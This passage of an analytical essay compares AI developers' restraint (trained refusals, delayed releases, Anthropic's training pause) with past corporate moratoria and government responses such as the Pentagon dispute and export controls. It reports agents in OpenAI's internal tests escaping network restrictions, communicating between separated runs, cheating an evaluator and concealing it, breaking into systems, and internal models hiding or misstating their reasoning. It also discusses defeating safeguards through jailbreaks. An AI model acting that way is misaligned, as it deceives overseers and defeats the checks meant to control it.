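A developer that releases open weights would do better to avoid training the capability into the model. The Institute describes early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can prevent a model from learning some dangerous skills without damaging useful ones. Nobody yet knows how precise or effective this is in practice. If it works, it is closer to Monsanto's decision to give up sterile seeds than to Lundbeck's contracts, because people who download the model have no hidden skill to recover. They could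 still try to teach the model the skill, but that takes data and expertise.

### A model that can identify faces but declines

Face recognition is a hard case for the distinction between refusing to sell a product and restricting its use. Imagine a company that promised in 2020 to stay out of face recognition and now sells a general model that answers questions about photographs. The model could identify people by their faces, but the company has trained it to decline.

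In 2020 a company could usually keep such a promise by withdrawing a product. Contractor and colleagues noted that developers could train similar model designs on separate sets of images to recognise faces, find cancer in mammograms, or classify people and buildings seen from a drone. A company could therefore stop selling the face recogniser and keep selling the mammogram reader. If one general model has learned to do both, the company has no separate product to withdraw.

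A moratorium is a declared refusal, so the model's behaviour alone can't establish one. If the company had made no promise, the refusal would be a product setting that it could change in the next update without breaking its word. The company did make a promise, so whether the refusal counts as a moratorium depends on what it promised.

Suppose a company promised, as IBM did, to stop offering general-purpose face recognition to anyone, and now sells a general model that can recognize faces but refuses to. The new model is hard to reconcile with that promise, because the company is again selling the capability and has replaced a refusal to sell with an end-use restriction. It could fairly say that customers still can't buy face recognition from it, but only as long as the refusals work. If the model refused 99% of the time, a police force that submitted 10,000 photographs would still get 100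 names, some of them probably wrong, whereas it would get none if no such model were on sale. The company might well notice one account submitting so many photographs, but only if it monitored usage.

If the company had instead promised only to refuse to serve the police, as Amazon and Microsoft did, training the model to decline would be a poor way to keep that promise. A detective and a blind man who wants to know which friend is in a picture may send the same question, and the model would have to refuse both or answer both. The company would do better to turn away police forces as customers and watch for other customers who pass the service on to them, which is much closer to what Lundbeck did.

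The wording of the restriction matters too. Police forces already hold large collections of named photographs, so the valuable service for them is often comparing two faces. A company that promised only to stop naming people could still sell that service.

The company can reasonably say it is observing a moratorium if its promise covers the service the police want, its refusals hold up when outsiders test them, and it says publicly that the model can recognize faces. Otherwise people would hear "we do not sell face recognition" and assume there was nothing to misuse.

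### When a refusal counts as withholding

A developer that trains its model to refuse a use has withheld something in the literal sense, because it has chosen not to permit that use. Whether the refusal keeps the capability from anybody depends on the user. For each user,

delay from a refusal = the shorter of the time needed to defeat the safeguards and the time until another source supplies the capability

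Suppose a substitute without safeguards will be available in six months. Until then, the original model's safeguards will stop a casual user who can't get past them, but a skilled team that can defeat them in two weeks will be delayed only two weeks, unless the developer notices and repairs the weakness.

The AI Security Institute similarly argues that strong safeguards on the best and most widely used models can delay when dangerous uses become cheap and easy, giving society time to prepare. It does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, since other developers will eventually build equally capable systems more cheaply.

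A developer that claims this benefit should be able to say which use it blocks and for whom. It also has to keep the weights private and keep fixing weaknesses in its safeguards. It needs outside tests of that specific use, because good results on biology tests are weak evidence that the safeguards block hacking. If it sends blocked requests to a weaker model, that model must lack the capability too.

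By this standard, the public version of Astra probably withholds exploit writing from casual users, who would get little from it and risk losing their accounts. It is less clear whether it withholds that skill from a well-funded group that can spend months looking for a weakness, although it is encouraging that the four testing organisations found no serious one. If OpenAI published the weights with the same trained refusals, a group with the hardware to run them might get the model to write exploits in less than an hour.

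## What restraint costs the firm and what it keeps

A developer that blocks exploit writing in a public model can still charge for everything else the model does. Withholding the whole model costs much more. How long a firm can keep holding back depends on what it gives up and what it keeps. Monsanto, for example, gave up very little when it promised not to sell sterile seeds.

### Sterile seeds

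In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, an American cotton seed company, patented a way to engineer plants with sterile seeds, so that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. Campaigners called the technology "Terminator". Monsanto became their main target after announcing that spring that it intended to merge with Delta and Pine Land, though it had not invented the technology.

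Monsanto made its promise in an October 1999 letter to the head of the Rockefeller Foundation, a charity that had long funded crop research in poor countries. In *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro*, Shapiro (1999) wrote that the company did not yet own any sterile seed technology, and that the version it expected to acquire was at least five years from market and might never work commercially. He also kept open the option of using a close substitute, which would switch off only the valuable engineered trait and leave the seed fertile. A farmer could replant that seed, but the new crop might, for example, no longer resist insects.

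Monsanto had other ways to protect the same income. It could sue farmers who infringed its patents, and it sold seed under contracts that forbade replanting. Many farmers, especially those growing maize, also buy hybrid seed each year because its offspring yield less, so no contract is needed. Sterility would have added most in countries where courts rarely enforce patents, so the promise probably cost Monsanto something. But the industry did well without sterile seed. Bayer's *Genetically Modified Crops* (2023) puts world sales of genetically modified seed at about $23.8 billion in 2022, more than half of the seed market.

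The promise may even have paid for itself. Graham writes in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle* that the controversy was hurting Monsanto's image and share price and risked scaring off potential foreign buyers.

It did not end work on sterile seeds. The merger fell through in December 1999, and Delta and Pine Land carried on alone. RAFI's *USDA says yes to Terminator* (2001), a campaign group's press release, describes Delta and Pine Land as the only company that had publicly said it would sell sterile seeds. By then governments had become an obstacle. In 2000 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, recommended against approving even field tests until there were enough data to justify them. They also asked the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) to study the seeds' effects on farming and biodiversity. The recommendation was not binding,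 and the United States has never joined the treaty.

Monsanto later narrowed its promise. By 2005 the commitment on its website covered only food crops, and Down To Earth's *Ban terminator* reported that the company had not ruled out using the technology in future. ETC Group, formerly RAFI, pointed out that Monsanto had still promised in an email to keep sterile seeds out of all agricultural crops, and asked which version was correct.

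Monsanto bought Delta and Pine Land in 2007 for $1.5 billion, acquiring its share of the patents. A later Monsanto statement, quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What's the controversy over 'terminator' seeds?*, described the 1999 promise as if it had covered only food crops. The distinction between food crops and other crops mattered because Delta and Pine Land's main business was cotton.

Neither Monsanto nor Bayer, which bought it in 2018, has brought sterile seeds to market. Bayer still relies on patents, though it says it does not intend to enforce them against smallholders who save seed to escape extreme poverty. It could not make that exception with sterile seeds, which would fail for every farmer who replanted them.

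### When the withheld product is the business

OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money by selling access to their models, so holding back a new one affects the core of the business. The cost has three parts:

cost of a delay = profit lost while the product is late + later profit lost to rivals − what the firm gains by waiting

Monsanto lost no profit at first because it would have had nothing to sell for at least five years anyway. An AI developer, by contrast, may have a finished product and a rival only months behind.

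Anthropic says restraint has cost it money before. It had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but held it back until March 2023 for fear of starting an arms race. In NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Amodei calls the decision "very commercially expensive" and says Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. That is his own estimate, and an early launch might have failed, but ChatGPT's success makes a large loss plausible.

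In its most recent act of restraint, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Its shares had begun trading eleven days earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic is using the time to set up computing systems that better protect its weights from theft, and to make its models act more reliably as people intend. It is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety-related projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

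Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models because its safeguards against misuse were not yet strong enough. It kept selling its existing models, including versions of Fable and Mythos it had updated on 9 November.

The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic can still use the model for safety work during the wait. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the delay as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei wants a law extending the wait to between 60 and 90 days.

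Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Stopping all work for that long would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, but Anthropic can keep improving the models it has already pre-trained. It is too early to know how many customers, if any, it will lose to rivals such as Google that kept releasing models.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, which suggests investors were not alarmed. If the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, as Eadicicco reported, the rise added about $180 billion to its value.

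However, the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay. The shares had been volatile since the company's valuation reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Six days before the announcement, they dipped below their initial price in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that the index compiler MSCI was adding Anthropic on the day of the rise, so funds that track its indexes had to buy the shares. The post also quotes Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, which disclosed that the company had chosen to delay pre-training by more than a month. Investors who had read the prospectus learned little about the delay on 30 November.

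Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably less expensive for OpenAI than it sounds. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and a successor came out within seven weeks, so OpenAI lost only the extra money the shelved model would have earned over the existing one in that time, and perhaps some customers to competitors. Inc. Russia notes that a developer can also lose its technical lead by delaying a release, especially if competitors keep launching stronger models.

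A long pause would be much harder to afford, because developers commit years in advance to paying for computing power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $1 billion a week, whether or not Anthropic had a new model to sell.

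A six-week delay to one training run does not waste the money spent on chips, since the company can use them to serve customers or run other research. A year without new models might leave it unable to pay for them, if enough customers left for rivals. Pfizer, by contrast, could refuse orders from prisons indefinitely because they were a small part of its sales. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the capital behind AI companies will prevent them from slowing down. That conclusion is too strong for a delay of a few weeks, but it seems plausible for a long halt.

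### Using a model without selling it

When Dick's scrapped its last rifles, it got no further use from them, but an AI developer can use a withheld model for its own projects. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Besides Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems.

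A developer's most valuable use for a model it withholds is probably building the next one. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimate is rough, and Tech Trenches reports its range as 1.3 to 3 times.

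A firm can extend its lead while withholding a model from release if its own researchers use the model. Suppose it lets them work 20% faster. In six months they do work that would otherwise have taken 7.2 months, and rivals can't train their own models on its outputs because they have no access to it. The firm forgoes the revenue from selling the model and whatever it would have learned from customers, but it gains more than a month of research.

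Drug makers had no such advantage. Refusing to supply prisons did not make Pfizer any better at developing drugs.

The 14-day wait is the only one of Anthropic's November measures that directly limits this gain. If a new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, a wait of w days costs the firm

w × (1 − 1/s)

days of work at the new speed. With s = 1.2, a 14-day wait costs little more than two days, and a 90-day wait costs 15. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the waits would cost 7 and 45 days. So the rule is cheap as long as each new model helps only a little more than the last. It becomes expensive when AI greatly speeds up its own development, which is what Amodei wants to slow down, and the temptation to drop the rule will be strongest then.

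A developer that withholds a capability also keeps some of the danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise a UN scientific panel's account of incidents between May and July 2026, when agents (models that can take actions with software tools) got past network restrictions in OpenAI's internal training and tests. The agents communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

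OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. A promise not to sell these models would not have prevented any of this.

A developer can watch a few thousand employees more easily than a billion customers, and it can shut down an internal model without breaking anyone else's software. OpenAI has since introduced a system called Control Room, which tracks the computing jobs that models run inside the company and lets staff stop them quickly, according to Inc. Russia. But outside researchers can't look for faults in a model they can't use. Monitoring is also less reliable if the model misleads its monitors. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given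 a false account of it.

Some people think AI companies should keep frontier models internal and give outsiders access through more specialised products. This would leave a handful of firms with sole use of the most capable systems. Amodei's proposed legislation would at least require risk assessments for models that the largest developers use internally. Without a rule like that, the public would know little about what the companies were doing with them.

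### What a costly refusal can prove

Any company can say it puts safety first. A costly signal is an action that reveals a quality of whoever takes it, because someone without that quality would lose too much by imitating it.

Suppose a careful developer and a reckless one can each delay a model. The delay costs either of them K in lost profit, and a reputation for caution is worth B. The careful developer also values the harm it may prevent at V, while the reckless one does not care about that. Only the careful developer will delay if

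K − V < B < K

In a hypothetical example, K is $5 billion and V is $3 billion. If the reputation is worth $4 billion, the careful developer gains $2 billion by delaying, while the reckless one would lose $1 billion. If the reputation is worth $6 billion, both gain by delaying, so the delay does not show whether a developer is careful or reckless. If it is worth $1 billion, neither delays.

Monsanto's promise was a weak signal because it cost so little that almost any seed company facing the same protests might have made it. Dick's sent a stronger signal by going ahead even though it expected to lose $250 million in sales.

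Anthropic looks more sincere if the index funds caused the rise in its share price, as the critic claims, because the delay may then have been a real sacrifice. If investors instead added $180 billion to the company's value because of the delay, even a reckless company would have wanted to delay.

Outsiders also need to see what the firm gives up. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see training begin. The blog still accepts that the company probably moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The pause in releases is easier to check, though outsiders don't know which models would otherwise have come out.

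On the same day, OpenAI published a statement saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. According to Tech Trenches, the statement set no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. A reckless company could therefore have signed it without giving anything up.

### The charge that restraint is publicity

Critics suspect that developers' warnings are marketing, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors how powerful the model is. Alberto (2026) makes a related argument in *Kayfable* about Anthropic's dispute with the American government over Fable 5 in June. He thinks Anthropic refused to treat the reported jailbreak as serious partly because a public fight let it look like a persecuted underdog.

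Tech Trenches points to the timing of three prominent warnings that Anthropic or its leaders published in 2026. One came three days after the company filed confidentially to go public, one came ten days before it released Claude Opus 5.5, and one came eleven days after its shares began trading.

Anthropic had many launches and financing events that year, so some of its warnings were likely to fall near one. About 38% of the days from January to November were within eleven days of at least one of eight such events, including two fundraising rounds that Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* mentions. Three dates chosen at random would all fall that close to an event about 6% of the time. That is some evidence that Anthropic times its warnings, though the blog chose what to count after seeing the dates. A company can also pick a convenient day to announce a real delay.

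Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI commentator Zvi reports some of Amodei's examples, including delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the American military over the use of its models. Amodei acknowledges that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

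Zvi agrees that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them. A company short of chips, for instance, might have to delay a large model anyway. Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who had listed decisions that suggest Anthropic is racing, including about $500 billion of compute deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Both lists can be accurate, since a company can make real sacrifices while still racing.

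The Mythos delay is the best evidence for Amodei's reply. He has said that Anthropic held the model back from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on one hacking test in May, before Anthropic sold a model of that class to the general public. Anthropic therefore gave up some months in which it might have been the only seller. The publicity had some value to Anthropic, but it could have attracted attention without giving up as much.

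Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice, he says, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Zvi worries that candidates may cite such practices mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false impression.

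If the strategy works, even companies that care nothing for safety will copy Anthropic's precautions to compete for staff. Their restraint would then be weak evidence of their motives, but it would still do some good. For example, spending six weeks securing model weights makes them harder to steal, even if the company does it for publicity.

### Whether it is a bid for favourable rules

Another suspicion is that developers exaggerate the danger to get laws that keep out competitors. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion by selling shares can easily afford government testing, embedded evaluators (outside experts with access like an employee's) and compulsory waits. A smaller company trying to reach the frontier would have the same costs and far less money. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of a $50 billion budget but 5% of a $1 billion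 one.

The proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small developers would escape it. A compulsory wait would also cost the leading companies sales, but it would stop rivals from overtaking Anthropic while it waits voluntarily. An honest developer that fears losing its place would ask for such a law, and so would an incumbent that wants protection, so we can't tell from the request alone which one Anthropic is.

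In October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let a judge halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

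According to the blog, the private draft is a better guide than the essay to what Anthropic wants. That suspicion is reasonable, and the draft is probably the critics' best evidence. But an Anthropic policy official had said within days of the leak that the company would revise the parts about state law, so the essay may reflect a real change of position.

The suspicion of self-interest also applies to people who dismiss the danger. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has called such fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Nvidia sells chips, and developers would need fewer of them if they slowed down.

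Anthropic could answer some of these doubts by letting outsiders check its restraint. It could publish the planned and actual start dates of its training runs and let evaluators inspect the computing logs during each 14-day wait. Zvi says that Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access, but not the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

Anthropic's decision in January will be a better test of its motives than the November announcement. The company would probably get less praise for a second delay, and it would lose more if rivals had released stronger models by then.

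## How governments respond to a firm's restraint

Governments can change how much a company loses through restraint and how much that restraint achieves. They can require the same restraint of its rivals, or punish the company for refusing. They can also do nothing, as Congress did after three large technology companies limited their face recognition business in 2020.

### Waiting for a face recognition law

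Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into numbers and compares them with the numbers for other faces. Police mostly use it to match a photograph of an unknown suspect against a collection of named ones. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software on a related task, guessing people's sex from their faces. The software was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Pressure on the sellers grew after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and three companies announced limits within three weeks.

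| Company | Date | What it withheld | What would end the moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 8 June 2020 | General-purpose face recognition software, from everyone | Nothing stated |
| Amazon | 10 June 2020 | Police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service, for face recognition | The end of one year |
| Microsoft | 11 June 2020 | Sales of face recognition to American police departments | A national law grounded in human rights |

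IBM's chief executive told Congress that the country should discuss whether the police should use facial recognition at all, but he did not offer to return to the market if Congress regulated it. Amazon hoped its one-year moratorium would give Congress time to write suitable rules, but the moratorium was due to end even if Congress did nothing.

Microsoft said it had not been selling face recognition to American police departments, so it gave up only future business. Amazon had at least one customer to turn away, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which had used Rekognition since 2017 to search about 300,000 jail photographs.

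Democrats introduced a bill in June 2020 to stop federal agencies from using face recognition, and tried again in 2021 and 2023, but Congress never passed it. In September 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was still complaining in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Congress had failed to adopt legal safeguards for privacy.

In May 2021 Amazon extended its one-year moratorium "until further notice", which removed the end date without adding a condition. Microsoft's promise continued because nobody had met its condition. In 2024 Microsoft went further and barred American police departments from using OpenAI's models for face recognition through its cloud service.

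The promises lasted but were narrower than they had sounded. Amazon's terms bar police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations but allow them to use it to look for missing people. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had begun a project using Rekognition. Amazon denied relaxing its moratorium and pointed out that the service has many uses unrelated to faces.

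IBM's 2020 promise to stop selling face recognition applied to "general-purpose" systems. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a system that would let police and immigration officers match faces. IBM replied that the system was not general-purpose and could not be used for mass surveillance. The contract may be consistent with what IBM wrote in 2020, but it would have surprised many people who had read about the company's exit from face recognition.

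Specialist companies such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI kept selling face recognition to police. Clearview had built its database by copying billions of photographs from the internet. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 of the 42 agencies it surveyed owned or used face recognition systems. In 2025 American immigration officers began scanning people's faces with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, and their agency signed a $3.75 million contract with Clearview. A government inventory published in January 2026 lists NEC as the app's supplier.

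The moratoria therefore barely delayed most police forces. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM kept their moratoria for years partly because they had so little police business to lose. The specialists had far more to lose and had made no such promise, so only a law could have stopped them.

About fifteen states had passed laws limiting police face recognition by the end of 2024. State limits may not last either. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's approval, but a year later it allowed them to use it again, subject to conditions.

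### The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic

Anthropic tried to write two limits on the military's use of AI into its contract without waiting for Congress to act, and the government punished the company.

Anthropic was already an important military supplier. It was one of four American AI companies to win Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025 (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). That September, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

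Anthropic had different reasons for the two exceptions. As Harris and Cho explain, it thought today's models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, so it could change its mind if they improve. It objected to mass domestic surveillance because it considered this a violation of fundamental rights, which better models would not change.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The ban threatened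 Anthropic much more than the loss of its $200 million contract, which would cover less than a day and a half of the company's compute commitments of about $1 billion a week.

The Pentagon relied on two different statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the first designation |
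| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the second |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Struck down the first |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the second, 2–1 |

In March, Judge Rita Lin called it "Orwellian" to brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). In April, judges in Washington left Anthropic's "supply chain risk" designation in place but agreed to decide the case quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that they weighed a limited financial loss to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

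Lin's August ruling was a clear win for Anthropic. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising official policy (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*). The Pentagon had also kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which Lin thought was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

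But the victory protected Anthropic's criticism more than its refusal. MeriTalk noted that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. According to EFF, she also left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology count as protected speech. A company that refused without publicly criticizing the government might therefore have a weaker case.

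The September ruling is more worrying for developers that restrict their models. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the second statute concerns what a company does rather than why. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop it performing certain tasks. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use the same method to block work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary.

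By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government's version of Claude after delivery, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for the government, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

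Drug makers never faced this objection, because they could not make a drug stop working in an execution chamber. An AI developer can train its model to refuse a use, which makes the restriction easier to enforce but also gives a government a reason to distrust the product. The distrust is partly reasonable, because a commander needs to know that a system will not refuse an order halfway through an operation. The government's lawyers also told Lin that the Pentagon cannot inspect an AI model as it would a piece of hardware. A developer could reduce the problem by listing the refused uses in the contract and letting the military test for others. But the Pentagon objected to the two restrictions Anthropic had named as well as to possible hidden ones.

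The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not keep Anthropic out of the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreigners to cover almost any government contractor. The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

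Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take Anthropic's case because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and they don't show how often the full court declined to step in.

Anthropic has kept both restrictions despite the punishment, and the two sides still disagree about what the company refuses. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That is much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. He may have been talking about the company's ordinary terms of service rather than the terms it offered the military.

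The refusal did not keep AI from the military. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcement, and by May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. The Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The switch would therefore take about seven months, but the military still had AI to use in the meantime. CNBC reported that it used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

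Whether Anthropic's refusal delayed surveillance or autonomous weapons depends on what limits the new suppliers kept. A deal with the Pentagon does not prove that a supplier accepted every use Anthropic had refused.

The dispute also benefited Anthropic. Harris and Cho report that it made contractors more cautious about the company's products but led to a surge in public use of Claude. A smaller firm that relied on military customers might have had no such gain to offset its losses, and it would have seen what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic warned in its petition that the ruling puts other American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

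### The Commerce Department's order

Fifteen weeks after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, the Commerce Department decided that Anthropic was not restricting its models enough and, on 12 June, imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls followed the dispute over the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had reported. Fable 5 stayed off the market until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

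The two actions are less contradictory than they look, because in both the government wanted to decide for itself how Anthropic's models could be used. The Pentagon wanted to use them without the company's limits, and the Commerce Department wanted to limit what other people could do with them.

Unlike the industry's voluntary promises, the order worked quickly and left Anthropic little choice. "The U.S. now has the power — and the willingness" to stop a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). But the order's effect on safety is doubtful. It delayed attackers by about two and a half weeks if Fable 5 offered them something new, and not at all if Anthropic was right that its older Opus 4.8 and other companies' models could have produced the same exploit.

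Export controls are also poorly suited to this problem. They are meant to limit which foreigners get a technology, but a jailbreak works for American customers too. The June controls named only Anthropic's models, so its rivals could keep selling theirs. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A company can legally refuse such a request, but it may hesitate to do so if the same government can restrict its exports.

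Anthropic had itself asked for the government to have such powers. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting officials stop or discourage the release of a model that carried a serious risk of catastrophe, but warned against making that power too broad. Amodei wanted the government to act when outside assessments showed an unacceptable risk. American export law requires no such assessment, so officials can act faster, but a company has less protection against a mistaken or spiteful order.

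The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told Axios that testing and approval before release would face heavy pressure to move quickly and could easily end up rushed. It would also miss models that a company keeps for its own use, which could still leak or be misused by staff. She would rather have assessors examine the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. This would address the dangers of internal models better than a check before release, and it would remove the company's reason to hurry the assessor.

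### Turning promises into duties

Governments can also adopt a company's restraint as a standard for the whole industry. The mildest version is an agreement without penalties. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

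An accord like this makes it easier to embarrass a company that breaks its word, and it gives supporters a common standard to point to. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Face recognition is an example of this weakness, since the companies most likely to sell to the police had promised nothing.

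California has gone further with SB 53, a law on frontier models that took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its plan. A company's promise can therefore become a legal duty once the company includes it in its plan. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also puts safety duties on large developers.

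California's approach has a weakness, because a company can reduce its risk of breaking its promises by making fewer of them. It can also change its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. Zvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 while keeping its own safety policy. If the law covers only the compliance document, Anthropic could weaken the promises in its safety policy without a penalty.

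The size of the penalty matters too. A company that cares only about money will obey if

chance of punishment × penalty > profit from breaking the rule

A $1 million penalty is 0.002% of a $50 billion compute budget, so it would hardly deter a leading developer from releasing a profitable model early, though bad publicity might.

The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fiftieth of what Grok 4 needed. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in sales could lose $1.5 billion. If it thought it had a one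 in two chance of being fined that much, the expected fine would be $750 million, which would outweigh any smaller gain from breaking the rules.

The Act also settles some of the questions that the American companies left to Congress in 2020. Since February 2025 it has banned building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from security cameras or from the internet, as Clearview did. It bars police from using live face recognition in public places except for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or stopping an imminent terrorist attack. But the Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have resolved Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

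In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for an American law:

- Developers would assess the risks of models they train or use internally as well as those they sell.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models.
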